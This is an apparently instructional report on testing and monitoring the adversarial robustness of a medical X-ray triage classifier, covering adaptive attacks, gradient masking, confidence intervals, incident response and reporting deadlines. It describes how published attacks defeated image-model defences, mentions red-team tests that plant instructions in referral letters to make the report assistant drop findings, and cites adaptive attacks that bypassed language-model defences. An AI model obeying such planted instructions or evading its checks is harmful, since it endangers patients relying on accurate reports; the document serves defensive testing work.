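Tests should assume that the attacker knows how every defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where only a small secret such as a key may stay hidden. The defender must be able to replace that secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out from the system's answers. A scanner's signing key meets both conditions, but the score threshold for "urgent" fails the second because anyone who sees enough scores and answers can narrow it down.

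The attacker's budget covers how far they may change a scan, how many scans they may submit and how much computing power they may use. A limit on submissions is reasonable if the system enforces it and the attacker has no copy of the classifier. Limits on computing power are harder to justify. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

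The result is a claim that an experiment could disprove: "With a full copy of version 4.2 and changes of at most two grey levels per pixel, an attacker can hide at most 10% of the urgent scans that the classifier normally flags." If someone later fools the classifier with a change of 20 grey levels, the claim is still true, but the company may have to revise its threat model.

### Choosing the attacks

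CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18282 has a clause on verification and testing, with separate headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, exploitation and red-team testing. A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. The tests below are the X-ray company's own and use the limits from its threat table.

| Heading in prEN 18282 | The X-ray company's test | Limit |
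|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Falsify one hospital's labels in a copy of the training data and retrain; repeat for all 12 hospitals | The classifier still finds at least 430 of 500 urgent scans each time |
| Adversarial testing | Alter urgent scans with the help of a copy of the classifier | At most 10% miss the front of the queue |
| Confidentiality testing | Guess which scans were in the training data | At most 55% of guesses are right |
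| Composite and red-team testing | Attack the whole product, including the assistant, with instructions planted in letters | At most 1 in 100 instructions removes a finding |

The testing clause has no separate heading for prompt injection, so the company puts the planted letters under red-team testing. The poisoning test is the most expensive because it requires 12 rounds of training. It can also easily be too mild, because testers who falsify labels at random will probably do less damage than an attacker who picks the labels that matter most, such as those for collapsed lungs.

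The ISO/IEC draft suggests adversarial testing with methods such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The first changes the whole scan in a single step. The second searches in many small steps, as adversarial training does, and is much stronger. A company that used only the single-step method could follow the draft's suggestion and still greatly overestimate its classifier's resistance to attack.

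The company should add other kinds of attack, since a defence that stops one kind may not stop another. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the standards body ETSI, lists several attacks that need no knowledge of the model, including simple rotation. The ISO/IEC draft also requires testing meaningful combinations of conditions, so the company could attack scans from its oldest scanners, whose images are already noisy.

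At least one attack has to be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. With the image-quality check in front of the classifier, an adaptive attacker looks for a change that both passes the check and fools the classifier. A tester who attacks the classifier alone and then counts how many altered scans the check catches has tested the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know the check exists. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum that doesn't suggest the defence will withstand other attackers.

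### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases a model still gets right under a stated attack. The attack success rate, which the company's limit is based on, is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the company tests the classifier on 200 urgent scans. The classifier finds 180 before the attack, and the attack hides 18 of those. Robust accuracy is then 162/200, or 81%, and the attack success rate is 18/180, or 10%.

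The second figure depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Dividing the 18 hidden scans by all 200 gives 9%. Adding the 20 scans that the classifier missed without any attack gives 38/200, or 19%. The company's limit refers to scans that the classifier would normally flag, so the right figure here is 18/180, or 10%, but a supplier could truthfully report any of the three.

Robust accuracy can be high even when every attack succeeds. If an attacker made the classifier miss all 500 of a month's urgent scans and it sorted the other 9,500 correctly, its robust accuracy would be 95%, but the attack success rate would be 100%.

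A bad classifier can have a low attack success rate. If a classifier normally finds only 100 of the 200 urgent scans and misses five of those 100 under attack, the attack success rate is 5%, half the rate for the better classifier. A classifier that flags every scan has a rate of 0% but is useless. The company should therefore report both measures for urgent scans, along with ordinary accuracy and the number of false alarms.

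Testers who use several attacks also have to combine the results scan by scan. Suppose three attacks each hide eight of 100 scans. Each attack is within the 10% limit, but if they succeed on different scans, an attacker who can try all three hides 24. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, which gives 24% here.

Averages are especially misleading in confidentiality tests. Imagine an attacker who can tell with certainty whether 50 of 1,000 patients were in the training data and guesses at random for the other 950. On average, the attacker is right about 525 patients, or 52.5%. This meets the 55% limit, although the 50 patients have no protection against this attack. The company should also measure how often the attacker is right when most confident.

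### Setting the pass criterion

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust against a known kind of disturbance if its measured failure rate is below a threshold set beforehand.

That rule is lenient when the test is small. Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 12% of scans, so the classifier should fail. In a test of 100 scans that allows up to 10 successful attacks, the classifier would still pass about one time in three by luck. If the company could repeat the test on fresh scans and keep the best of three results, the chance of passing would be about 70%.

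A stricter criterion applies the limit to the upper end of a confidence interval. Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 200 scans, or 6%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|0.06 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200)

The square root is the typical sampling error if *p* is the true rate, and 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives an interval from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The measured 6% is well below the company's limit, but the test hasn't ruled out a true rate slightly above 10%. With 11 successes, the upper end would be 9.6% and the classifier would pass.

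#### When no attack succeeds

An attack that fails every time in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the success rate.

This is just enough for the report assistant, which may follow at most 1 in 100 planted instructions. If the company wants to allow for one successful attack in the test, it needs about 475 attempts to support the same claim. It has to choose the number of attempts in advance, because a team that keeps adding attempts until the result looks good will pass too often.

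The attempts must also differ from one another. A company learns little more from 300 slight rewordings of one sentence than from a few dozen different instructions. Similarly, 300 scans from 20 patients are not 300 independent cases.

#### Repeated attempts

Even an attack with a 1% success rate will probably work at least once if the attacker gets enough attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could make that many attempts by planting instructions in 100 referral letters.

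The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. The classifier returns the same result for the same file, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting one failed scan 100 times. But if 1% of scans are easy to attack and the attacker has a copy of the classifier, they can identify those scans beforehand and need only one attempt. The company should state its limit per attempt and how many attempts it expects an attacker to have.

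### Running, reporting and retesting

Attackers should keep increasing their effort until it stops helping. Athalye and colleagues ran their searches for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. If 1,000 steps hide more scans than 100, the result for 100 steps reflects the short search more than the classifier's resistance to attack.

The report should cover every attack the testers tried, including those that failed, as well as the settings, the results for each scan and the limit set beforehand. If the classifier fails, the company can improve it and test again, but it has to keep the failed result in the file. The company must also use new scans and a new adaptive attack for the retest, because the improved defence may have a weakness the old attack was not designed to find.

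CEN and CENELEC include "life cycle triggers" among the headings of their testing clause. ISO/IEC require a re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and to document how the network and its area of use have changed. The *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025) from the Spanish agency AESIA gives the example of a red team that automates its attacks on a system for awarding public aid and runs them each time the developers change the model. These tests take little effort to repeat and catch old weaknesses that return, but AESIA adds that the team must keep updating the attacks.

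### What a confidence interval leaves out

The interval from 3.5% to 10.2% allows for chance in the choice of scans. With another 200 scans from the same hospitals, the same attack might have succeeded 8 or 16 times. The interval applies only if the attack stays the same.

A real attacker looks for the best attack rather than picking one at random from those the company tried, and nobody can estimate the best attack's success rate by sampling from weaker ones. Testing 20,000 scans instead of 200 would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't bring the estimate any closer to the success rate of a better attack.

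A model's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on which attack is used to test it. One defence from 2018 randomly resized each photograph and added a random border before the model processed it. Under the developers' strongest attack, the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the photographs it had got right before the attack. If that figure had come from 1,000 photographs, its 95% confidence interval would have run from about 30% to 36%. Athalye and colleagues then designed a better attack that reduced accuracy to 0%, well below that range.

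### Why defences failed after passing their developers' tests

#### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image models use the gradient to find the most damaging change to an image. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, so the model remains vulnerable. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated, out of nine, all relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six completely and one partly, without allowing themselves larger changes than the developers had allowed. They found three causes:

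- Some defences contain steps that have no useful gradient. One replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, so brightness changed in jumps. The attackers calculated the gradient as if the jumps were a smooth ramp.
- Some defences are random, so a gradient calculated once may be wrong the next time. The attackers averaged over many random choices. This is how they defeated the resizing defence, whose developers had dismissed a similar attack as computationally impossible.
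- Some defences pass the image through a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attackers replaced the long calculation with a simple approximation when they worked out the gradient.

The defence with zeros and ones also made the model less robust. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The better attack reduced this to 30%, while a model with adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The developers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

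The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either defence, though one claim was for only about 15% accuracy under attack.

#### Warning signs

A tester can look for signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who only sees the model's answers does better than one who has the whole model.
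- An attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack found nothing.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third sign is especially easy to check. An attacker with no limit on how much they can change a scan could replace it with a healthy one, so if an attack still fails without that limit, the attack is poorly designed.

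These signs can show that a test is unsound, but their absence can't show that it is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking. AESIA's guide still recommends input randomisation against evasion. The company can use it, but only an attack that averages over the randomness will show whether it helps. (Randomised smoothing is different, because its guarantee comes from a proof.)

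#### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Developers learned from these failures to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they selected, almost all of which had gone through such tests.

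The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised their attacks for the wrong quantity. For example, an attack might push a score as low as possible when a lower score doesn't always change the model's answer, so even a perfect search would miss adversarial examples.

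The same pattern has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

These studies show that a developer's own test is weak evidence, even if the developer is honest and knows about adaptive attacks. After months of building a defence, the developer has to try hard to break it, and Carlini and colleagues warn that people easily fool themselves at that point. Attack tests therefore need an independent team even more than ordinary validation does. The studies don't show that every defence fails, since the researchers chose which ones to attack, and adversarial training has mostly held up against the kind of change it was designed for.

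### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor usually can't repeat the whole test, but can ask for documents that make a weak one easy to recognise:

- The threat model and the pass criterion, with proof that both are older than the results.
- The hash of the tested version, to compare with the version on sale.
- An explanation of how each attack takes account of this particular defence. "We used a standard toolkit" is not an answer.
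- The attacks that failed, and why the testers think they failed. Tramèr and colleagues criticise earlier studies for publishing only the final, successful attack, which left others unable to learn how to find one.
- Results for larger and larger changes. The attack success rate should rise steadily and reach 100% in the end.
- Results for each scan, so that the assessor can count the best attack per scan and recalculate the intervals.
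- The names of the testers, who paid them, how long they had and whether they received the full model.

If the company can also supply the model and the attack code, the assessor can hire someone to spend a few days on a new attack. The assessor would learn more from a successful attack than from another 50 pages of documentation, but would learn much less from a failed one, since a longer attempt might succeed.

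### Automated suites, red teams and formal proof

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suite | Low once it is set up; the company can run it for every version | Known attacks on many scans | "These attacks succeed at most this often on scans like these" |
| Independent red team | High; skilled people for days or weeks | Whole system, including new and adaptive attacks, but few cases | "These people, with this access and time, found these weaknesses" |
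| Formal proof | High computing cost; often some loss of accuracy | Every change of one kind, up to a small size | "No such change alters the answer on this scan" |

An automated suite is good at detecting when a new version is worse, but it is less suited to showing that a new defence works, because its attacks are older than the defence. Tramèr and colleagues go further and say that adaptive attacks can't be automated at all.

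Later work suggests that this is too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from known components. The paper compares the tool with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of fixed attacks, on 24 defences. On ten models, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples, and on the others it was about as strong or stronger. These results support using such tools, but a company relying on AutoAttack alone could have missed a large share of the successful attacks. A tool built from known components may still miss a weakness that needs a new idea.

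The ETSI report also covers test coverage criteria, which can measure how much of a network a set of tests activates. High coverage is not evidence that the network resists attack, since the tests could activate every part of it without including an altered scan that causes an error.

A red team can combine steps that a suite tests separately. For the X-ray system, the team might use a hospital account to learn which scans are difficult for the classifier, alter one of them, and check whether the radiologist's screen shows any warning. The team's results are hard to express as a percentage. If two people find nothing in two weeks, the company can't calculate an upper bound as it did for 300 attempts, because the red team's ideas are not a random sample of all possible attacks.

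Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. ISO/IEC say that formal methods can provide guarantees but may be unable to check every property, while statistical methods can explore the whole range of inputs and find counterexamples but provide no guarantee. Certifying 200 scans with randomised smoothing would take about six hours at the speed measured on photographs, which is practical for a test.

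The certified distance is typically smaller than changes people can't see, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, so an attacker can exceed it unnoticed. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. Its changes look natural but exceed the certified distance, so they don't contradict the proof. If the company's attacker may alter every pixel by two grey levels and the proof covers less than one, the company still has to test the changes the proof doesn't cover.

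The X-ray company can run an automated test suite on every version and pay for an independent red team before the first release and whenever it changes a defence. If its budget is limited, it should give the red team the full model so that they don't spend their first week reconstructing it. A proof of robustness is worth producing if the company already uses randomised smoothing, but it is a poor reason to adopt smoothing if the classifier would then miss more urgent scans.

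## Monitoring, responding and changing an approved system

The X-ray company's tests cover only the attacks its testers thought of, on one version of the product. Once hospitals use the system, the company also has to notice manipulation, know how to respond when it suspects an attack, and repeat the relevant tests after every change.

### What to log

A draft European standard on logging, which DIN and other national standards bodies received for comment in May 2026, lists changes that an AI system's logs can record. These include changes in inputs, performance, security status and data integrity. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts as an event. If a hospital that normally sends 28 scans a day sends none one day, the log should show that.

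The logs should let an authority or the company check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For each scan, the X-ray company would record:

- the time, hospital, scanner and account
- the hash of the image and the result of the signature check
- the hash of the model file, the threshold for "urgent" and the version of the conversion software
- the exact score, the answer and any alarm
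- when a radiologist read the scan, and whether they considered it urgent

The radiologist's verdict is especially useful because it shows within hours whether the classifier was right. AESIA also recommends keeping a history of inputs so that software can spot extremely similar ones, since someone searching for an adversarial example tends to submit many of them.

Under the draft, if harm could be irreversible, the company must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. For a missed lung nodule, that could take years. The logs also need protection, since they contain patient data and the exact scores an attacker would want.

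### Telling an attack from drift

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift, such as new exposure settings | Scores shift gradually wherever practice has changed | Compare recent images with the training images |
| Scanner fault | Errors begin on one day, on one machine, in all kinds of scans | Scan a test object on that machine |
| Different patients, as in a flu epidemic | The mix of diagnoses changes | Compare accuracy for each diagnosis |
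| Attack | Errors mostly hide urgent scans, or come from one account | Check signatures and hashes; compare the scan with the scanner's original |

These patterns are only clues. An attacker who copies the dark band from a faulty scanner also copies much of the fault's pattern.

Monthly totals show drift well but can easily hide an attack. The classifier normally misses 50 of the 500 urgent scans. If an attacker makes it miss 10 more, the total rises to 60, but chance alone produces 60 or more misses in about one month in 11. If all 10 come from one hospital that normally has about four misses a month, that hospital's total rises to 14, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 5,000.

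The company should therefore break its figures down by hospital, scanner and account. It also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If it checks 350 hospitals, scanners and accounts each month, a limit that the figures exceed by chance once in 1,000 checks would still give a false alert about every three months.

A high count at one hospital locates the problem but doesn't identify its cause. If the company spends two weeks looking for the cause while an extra 10 urgent scans a month go to the back of the queue, about five more patients wait too long. Engineers who assume a scanner fault might also wipe the machine and destroy the evidence of an attack. Whatever the suspected cause, the company should therefore first limit the damage, switch to the fallback and save the evidence. CEN and CENELEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident allows this because it includes events that could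 compromise a system as well as those that have.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose someone manipulates 10 of the 10,000 scans in a month. The company's detector catches 90% of manipulated scans and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = about 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms (about 8%) are correct, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all scans correctly. Genuine scans are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

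If each check takes 10 minutes, the alarms take about 18 hours of work a month, or two hours for each manipulated scan found. The company can spare that time, but keeping people attentive is harder. If such an attack occurs in only one month out of 100, staff will see about 10,000 false alarms for every nine real ones. Each hospital would get about eight alarms a month and might never see a real one. A small central team could check them better because it can notice similar alarms at several hospitals.

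A stricter threshold might catch 60% of manipulated scans and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. The company would then get six true alarms and 10 false ones, but would miss four manipulated scans instead of one. The better setting depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only moves the scan to the front of the queue, a false alarm does little harm and the more sensitive setting makes sense. Switching off the classifier needs stronger evidence. AESIA suggests three levels of response to suspiciously similar inputs: recording, notification and blocking.

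The company can also look for clusters of alarms, such as three or more from one hospital in a day. At the sensitive setting, a hospital that sends 28 scans a day averages 0.28 false alarms a day. It would get three or more by chance on about 0.3% of days, or about once a month across all 12 hospitals. An attacker who altered 10 scans in one day would trigger about nine alarms. An attacker who altered one scan a day would avoid this rule, so the company should also count alarms per account over a month.

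All of this assumes that the detector really catches 90%, which may not hold against an adaptive attack.

### Responding to a suspected attack

Suppose a check on 20 March finds that the model file at one hospital has the wrong hash. The response could run as follows:

1. **Contain.** The hospital disconnects the classifier's server from the network but leaves it running, because its memory may contain evidence. The company stops all updates in case the file came through the update channel. Philips, which makes medical imaging equipment, also began by isolating the affected server after an attempted break-in, according to Philips' *Security Advisories* (2026).
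2. **Switch to the fallback.** Radiologists read scans from the emergency department and intensive care first. If nobody responds to an alarm within a safe time, AESIA recommends that the system shut itself down.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the server's memory, the model file, the settings, the logs and the affected scans. They hash the copies and record who handled them.
4. **Find the affected versions and decisions.** The logs show that the wrong file came into use on 3 March. At 28 scans a day, it processed about 476 scans. The company also checks the hashes at the other 11 hospitals.
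5. **Restore a known clean version.** The company installs a signed copy on a fresh machine, replaces passwords and keys, and checks that stored test scans get the expected scores. A backup from 10 March would bring the wrong file back.
6. **Notify.** The company informs the other hospitals and the authorities. It starts on this during the first step, because legal deadlines may already be running.
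7. **Reassess past outputs.** The clean version processes the 476 scans again. Doctors first review patients whose scans it flags but the tampered version did not, to find out whether the delay harmed anyone.

Other attacks need changes to this plan. If someone altered the scans, the model file is intact but will give the same wrong answers on them again, so the company needs the original images from the scanner. If someone poisoned the training data, last month's version of the model may be affected too, and the hospital may have to use the fallback until the company has retrained the model. If someone manipulated the report assistant, radiologists also have to correct the signed reports, because other doctors may still rely on them.

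AESIA suggests measuring how often attempts to restore data fail. The company can learn this only by practising restores, and an untested backup is a poor basis for a recovery plan.

### Documented incidents

In March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the global network of Stryker, a US company that makes defibrillators and other hospital equipment. A pro-Iranian group claimed responsibility, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker*. Maryland's emergency medical services agency told hospitals that Lifenet, Stryker's system for sending electrocardiograms from ambulances, was not working in most of the state. The agency told crews to consult hospitals by radio instead. Stryker maintained that Lifenet had remained fully functional and that some services had paused it only as a precaution.

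Financial Express' *US medical firm Stryker says its ‘products are safe to use’* (2026) reported that Stryker's ordering and shipping systems were still offline more than five days after a cyberattack. The company said the attack had affected none of its products. But some hospitals had trouble using Stryker equipment, including surgical robots, and postponed operations, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Cyberattack on Stryker causes hospital operation delays* (2026).

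These accounts conflict, and a company can truthfully report "no products affected" even when patients have to wait. The health technology news site DHI reviewed disclosures of attacks on medical technology companies and found this reassurance in nearly all of them, although the attackers had reached systems that held hospital and patient data.

A fallback may have to be as basic as pen and paper. In an earlier attack, in March 2021, criminals used a phishing message to infect a workstation at Ireland's health service, according to the journalist Behrends. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes radiology reports written by hand, with carbon copies, after what appears to be the same attack.

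Some recalls concern flaws that would help someone attack a system like the X-ray classifier. An FDA recall record covers several of GE Healthcare's Centricity imaging products, whose service passwords an intruder could discover and use to manipulate patient data. Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports that a flaw in a Centricity viewer for mammograms and other images could expose users' login details. Both recalls concern vulnerabilities rather than known break-ins.

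None of these cases involves an attack on an AI model or its training data. There appears to be no publicly documented attack of that kind on an approved medical device, though a hospital that checked only monthly totals would probably miss one.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

For a medical device, the main deadlines come from the EU's Medical Device Regulation and from Parts 803 and 806 of the US device regulations. These deadlines apply to the manufacturer, whether or not the device contains AI.

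| Place | What the manufacturer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU | Death, or unexpected serious decline in a patient's health | 10 days |
| EU | Other serious incident | 15 days |
| US | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happens again | 30 days |
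| US | Correction or removal of devices to reduce a health risk | 10 working days after it begins |

These deadlines are the latest a manufacturer can report, and EU law requires it to report immediately once it sees a reasonably possible link between the event and the device. Except for US corrections and removals, the deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so it can't delay reporting until it knows whether someone attacked the system. If the X-ray company learns on 20 March that the tampered file may have contributed to a patient's death, it has until 30 March to report in the EU and normally until 19 April in the US.

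In the EU, a serious incident includes one that might have led to death or serious harm. Placing an urgent scan at the back of the queue may therefore count, even if a radiologist found it in time. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the deadline, and may send an incomplete report first.

US hospitals must also report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. If patient data leaked in the EU, the organisation responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but for medical devices this applies only to violations of fundamental rights.

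### Urgent fixes and the validated state

An approved system is in its validated state as long as the documented evidence of its fitness still applies. A security fix can invalidate that evidence, but leaving a known weakness unfixed is also dangerous. Philips allows changes to its products, including operating system security updates, only through procedures it has validated and authorised for each product. A hospital that installs such an update on its own may take the product out of its approved configuration.

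Even a small update can justify this caution. In July 2026, Philips was looking into an official US warning about DCMTK, a toolkit that many medical imaging programs use to handle image files. If the X-ray company's conversion software used this toolkit, an update might fix the vulnerability but also round pixel values differently. The classifier would then receive images slightly different from those in its validation tests.

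US law requires device makers to fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA usually doesn't require a new application for a change that only strengthens security, but the maker still has to verify that the change does nothing else.

The company can often reduce the danger before it changes the product, for example by cutting the server's internet connection. It then runs the old and new conversion software on several thousand stored scans from every type of scanner. If all pixel values match, the classifier receives the same input as before, and its earlier test results still apply to those types of file. If any values differ, the company has to repeat the accuracy and attack tests.

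When attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the hospitals may have to switch off the classifier during these tests. The fallback brings forward 350 urgent scans a month instead of 450, so about 17 urgent patients would miss out on an earlier reading during a five-day test. If radiologists can keep to the four-hour limit, switching off the classifier is probably better than running a system that an intruder may control.

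### Three ways to handle a change

| Approach | Suitable change | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revalidation | New type of model, new supplied component or new intended use | High; often months | Delays fixes and discourages small improvements |
| Risk-based partial retest | Limited change whose effects the company understands | Days or weeks | Someone may wrongly judge which parts the change affects |
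| Predetermined change control plan | Foreseeable change, such as retraining on images from new scanners | High before approval, lower for each later change | Covers only the changes and tests in the plan |

Full revalidation and partial retesting differ in how much evidence the company collects, whereas a predetermined change control plan is a way to get permission for changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan to the FDA with the device application. It describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the stated criteria. If the retrained classifier fails a criterion, the company can't release it under the plan.

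The AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. An emergency fix for a previously unknown weakness is hard to describe in advance, so the provider will still need a procedure for fast partial retests.

For drug manufacturing plants, FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) calls for validation in proportion to risk, scheduled monitoring, and periodic re-evaluation. Scheduled checks suit drift, which usually develops gradually. Plants also need triggers for unscheduled re-evaluation to deal with attacks, because a new attack method could appear the day after the yearly review.

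#### Better accuracy, weaker resistance

Retraining can improve a model's ordinary accuracy while making it easier to attack. Suppose version 4.2 of the classifier relies mostly on the visible edge of a collapsed lung and scores one scan 3 points above the threshold. An attacker who can change each pixel by two grey levels can lower the score by only 2 points, so the scan is still flagged.

The company then retrains the model on new hospital images but leaves out adversarial training to save time. Version 4.3 also relies on faint texture clues and gives the same scan a score 4 points above the threshold. But an attacker can reverse those clues to lower the score by 5 points, which puts it 1 point below the threshold, so the system doesn't flag the scan.

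A test of both versions on the same 200 urgent scans might give these invented results:

| Measure | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans found without an attack | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |
| Of these, hidden by the attack | 18 | 46 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 25% |
| Robust accuracy | 81% | 69% |

AESIA expects providers and deployers to ensure that further training does not reduce robustness, even when the provider retrains a system only occasionally. When a company retrains a classifier of medical scans, some of the new images may have been manipulated. These images may help the model resist similar attacks if a radiologist labels them correctly. But if the company saves money by using the classifier's own answers as labels, it trains the next version to repeat the mistakes that successful attacks caused.

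If the change control plan required only that the model find 90% of urgent scans, the company could release version 4.3. The company should therefore add the 10% limit on attack success to the plan and require that each retrained model be tested with a new adaptive attack.

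## Combining the evidence into a robustness rating

Version 4.3 of the X-ray classifier found more urgent scans than version 4.2 but was much easier to attack. An assessor comparing their robustness must first decide whether a gain on one test can make up for a loss on another. This choice of scoring rule can change which version is rated more robust, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

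### How an average hides a failure

An assessor might take urgent scans that a classifier normally flags, test the classifier on them under four conditions, and record the percentage it still flags under each.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 95 |
| Changed patient population | 90 |
| Equipment faults | 92 |
| Attack | 20 |

The classifier's scores of 95, 90, 92 and 20 average 74.25, so it passes with a pass mark of 70, although its attack score of 20 means an attacker can hide 80 of every 100 urgent scans. Even an attack score of 3 would have been enough, because 95, 90, 92 and 3 average exactly 70. If the assessor required at least 60 on each criterion, the classifier would fail.

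Giving attack resistance more weight does not necessarily make the classifier fail. The other three scores average 92.33, so if attack resistance has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, the total is 92.33 − 72.33*w*. This falls below the pass mark of 70 only when *w* exceeds about 31%.

With an average, a company also gets no extra credit for fixing its weakest area. Raising the noise score from 95 to 100 adds 1.25 points to the total, and so does raising the attack score from 20 to 25. A company that needs another point will choose whichever is cheaper, even if that leaves the attack score at 20.

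A score of 74.25 would describe a hospital's experience only if a quarter of its scans were noisy and an attacker had altered another quarter. In most months nobody attacks, and the classifier scores much higher than 74. But an attacker can choose which patient's scan to alter, and that patient then has a 20% chance of reaching the front of the queue.

#### When an average is useful

A weighted average works well when the weights are real frequencies. If 60% of a hospital's urgent scans come from new scanners, 30% from old ones and 10% from portable ones, and the classifier finds 92%, 88% and 80% of them, it will find about 89.6% overall. The hospital can plan with that number, but it can't calculate a similar average that includes attacks because nobody knows how often they will happen.

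Averages also help to compare two versions that were given the same tests, or two products that both meet every minimum. Altrabsheh and colleagues, who designed the framework for drug manufacturing, point out that predictive power and stability often conflict. They want companies to settle such conflicts according to what users and patients expect and how much risk the company accepts. A weighted average can express that choice, as long as neither quality falls below its minimum.

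### Minimum scores, gates and structured arguments

The simplest alternative to the average is to use the lowest score as the overall score, which here is 20. Nobody can then hide the weak point, but this classifier gets the same rating as one that scores 20 on everything. This method also requires all scores to use the same scale, and it isn't obvious whether it is worse for an attacker to guess correctly 55% of the time in a privacy test or to hide 10% of urgent scans.

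Pass-or-fail gates don't need a common scale because each criterion has its own limit in its own unit. Their main weakness is that they discard information. If the limit is 10%, an attack success rate of 9.9% passes and one of 10.1% fails, so the assessor should publish the measured results as well.

A sound system can also fail a gate by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each gate, and the tests are independent, it fails at least one of four gates 19% of the time and at least one of 20 gates 64% of the time. Companies should therefore reserve gates for criteria where failure could seriously harm someone, and use larger tests for those criteria.

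A structured argument links each claim to the evidence for it. Engineers in nuclear power and on the railways have long used such arguments, which they call safety cases. For the X-ray system, the main claim might be that an attacker who alters a scan can rarely delay an urgent patient by more than four hours. It rests on three smaller claims:

- The software rejects scans that someone altered after capture. The evidence is a test with several hundred altered files.
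- If a signing key leaks, the classifier still flags at least 90% of the altered urgent scans that it would normally flag. The evidence is the attack test.
- A radiologist reads every scan within four hours. The evidence is the reading times in the logs.

The assessor then asks how each claim could be false despite its evidence. For example, the reading times may all come from large hospitals, while a small hospital has no radiologist at night. A score would not have revealed that problem. But a skilled writer can make a weak argument look convincing, and two assessors may judge the same argument differently. It helps to have one person argue against it.

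| Rule | Verdict on the example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 74.25, pass | Conditions with known frequencies; choosing among systems that met every minimum | Strong scores hide a dangerous one |
| Minimum score | 20, fail | Finding the weakest point quickly | Ignores everything else; needs a common scale |
| Gates | Fails on attack resistance | Deciding on release | Ignores how far a result is from the limit |
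| Structured argument | Main claim unsupported | Systems whose safety depends on several measures and on the user | Takes time and expert judgement |

The X-ray company can use gates to decide whether to release the system, and a structured argument to explain why the gates' limits are strict enough and under what conditions they apply.

### The attack-resistance entry for the X-ray system

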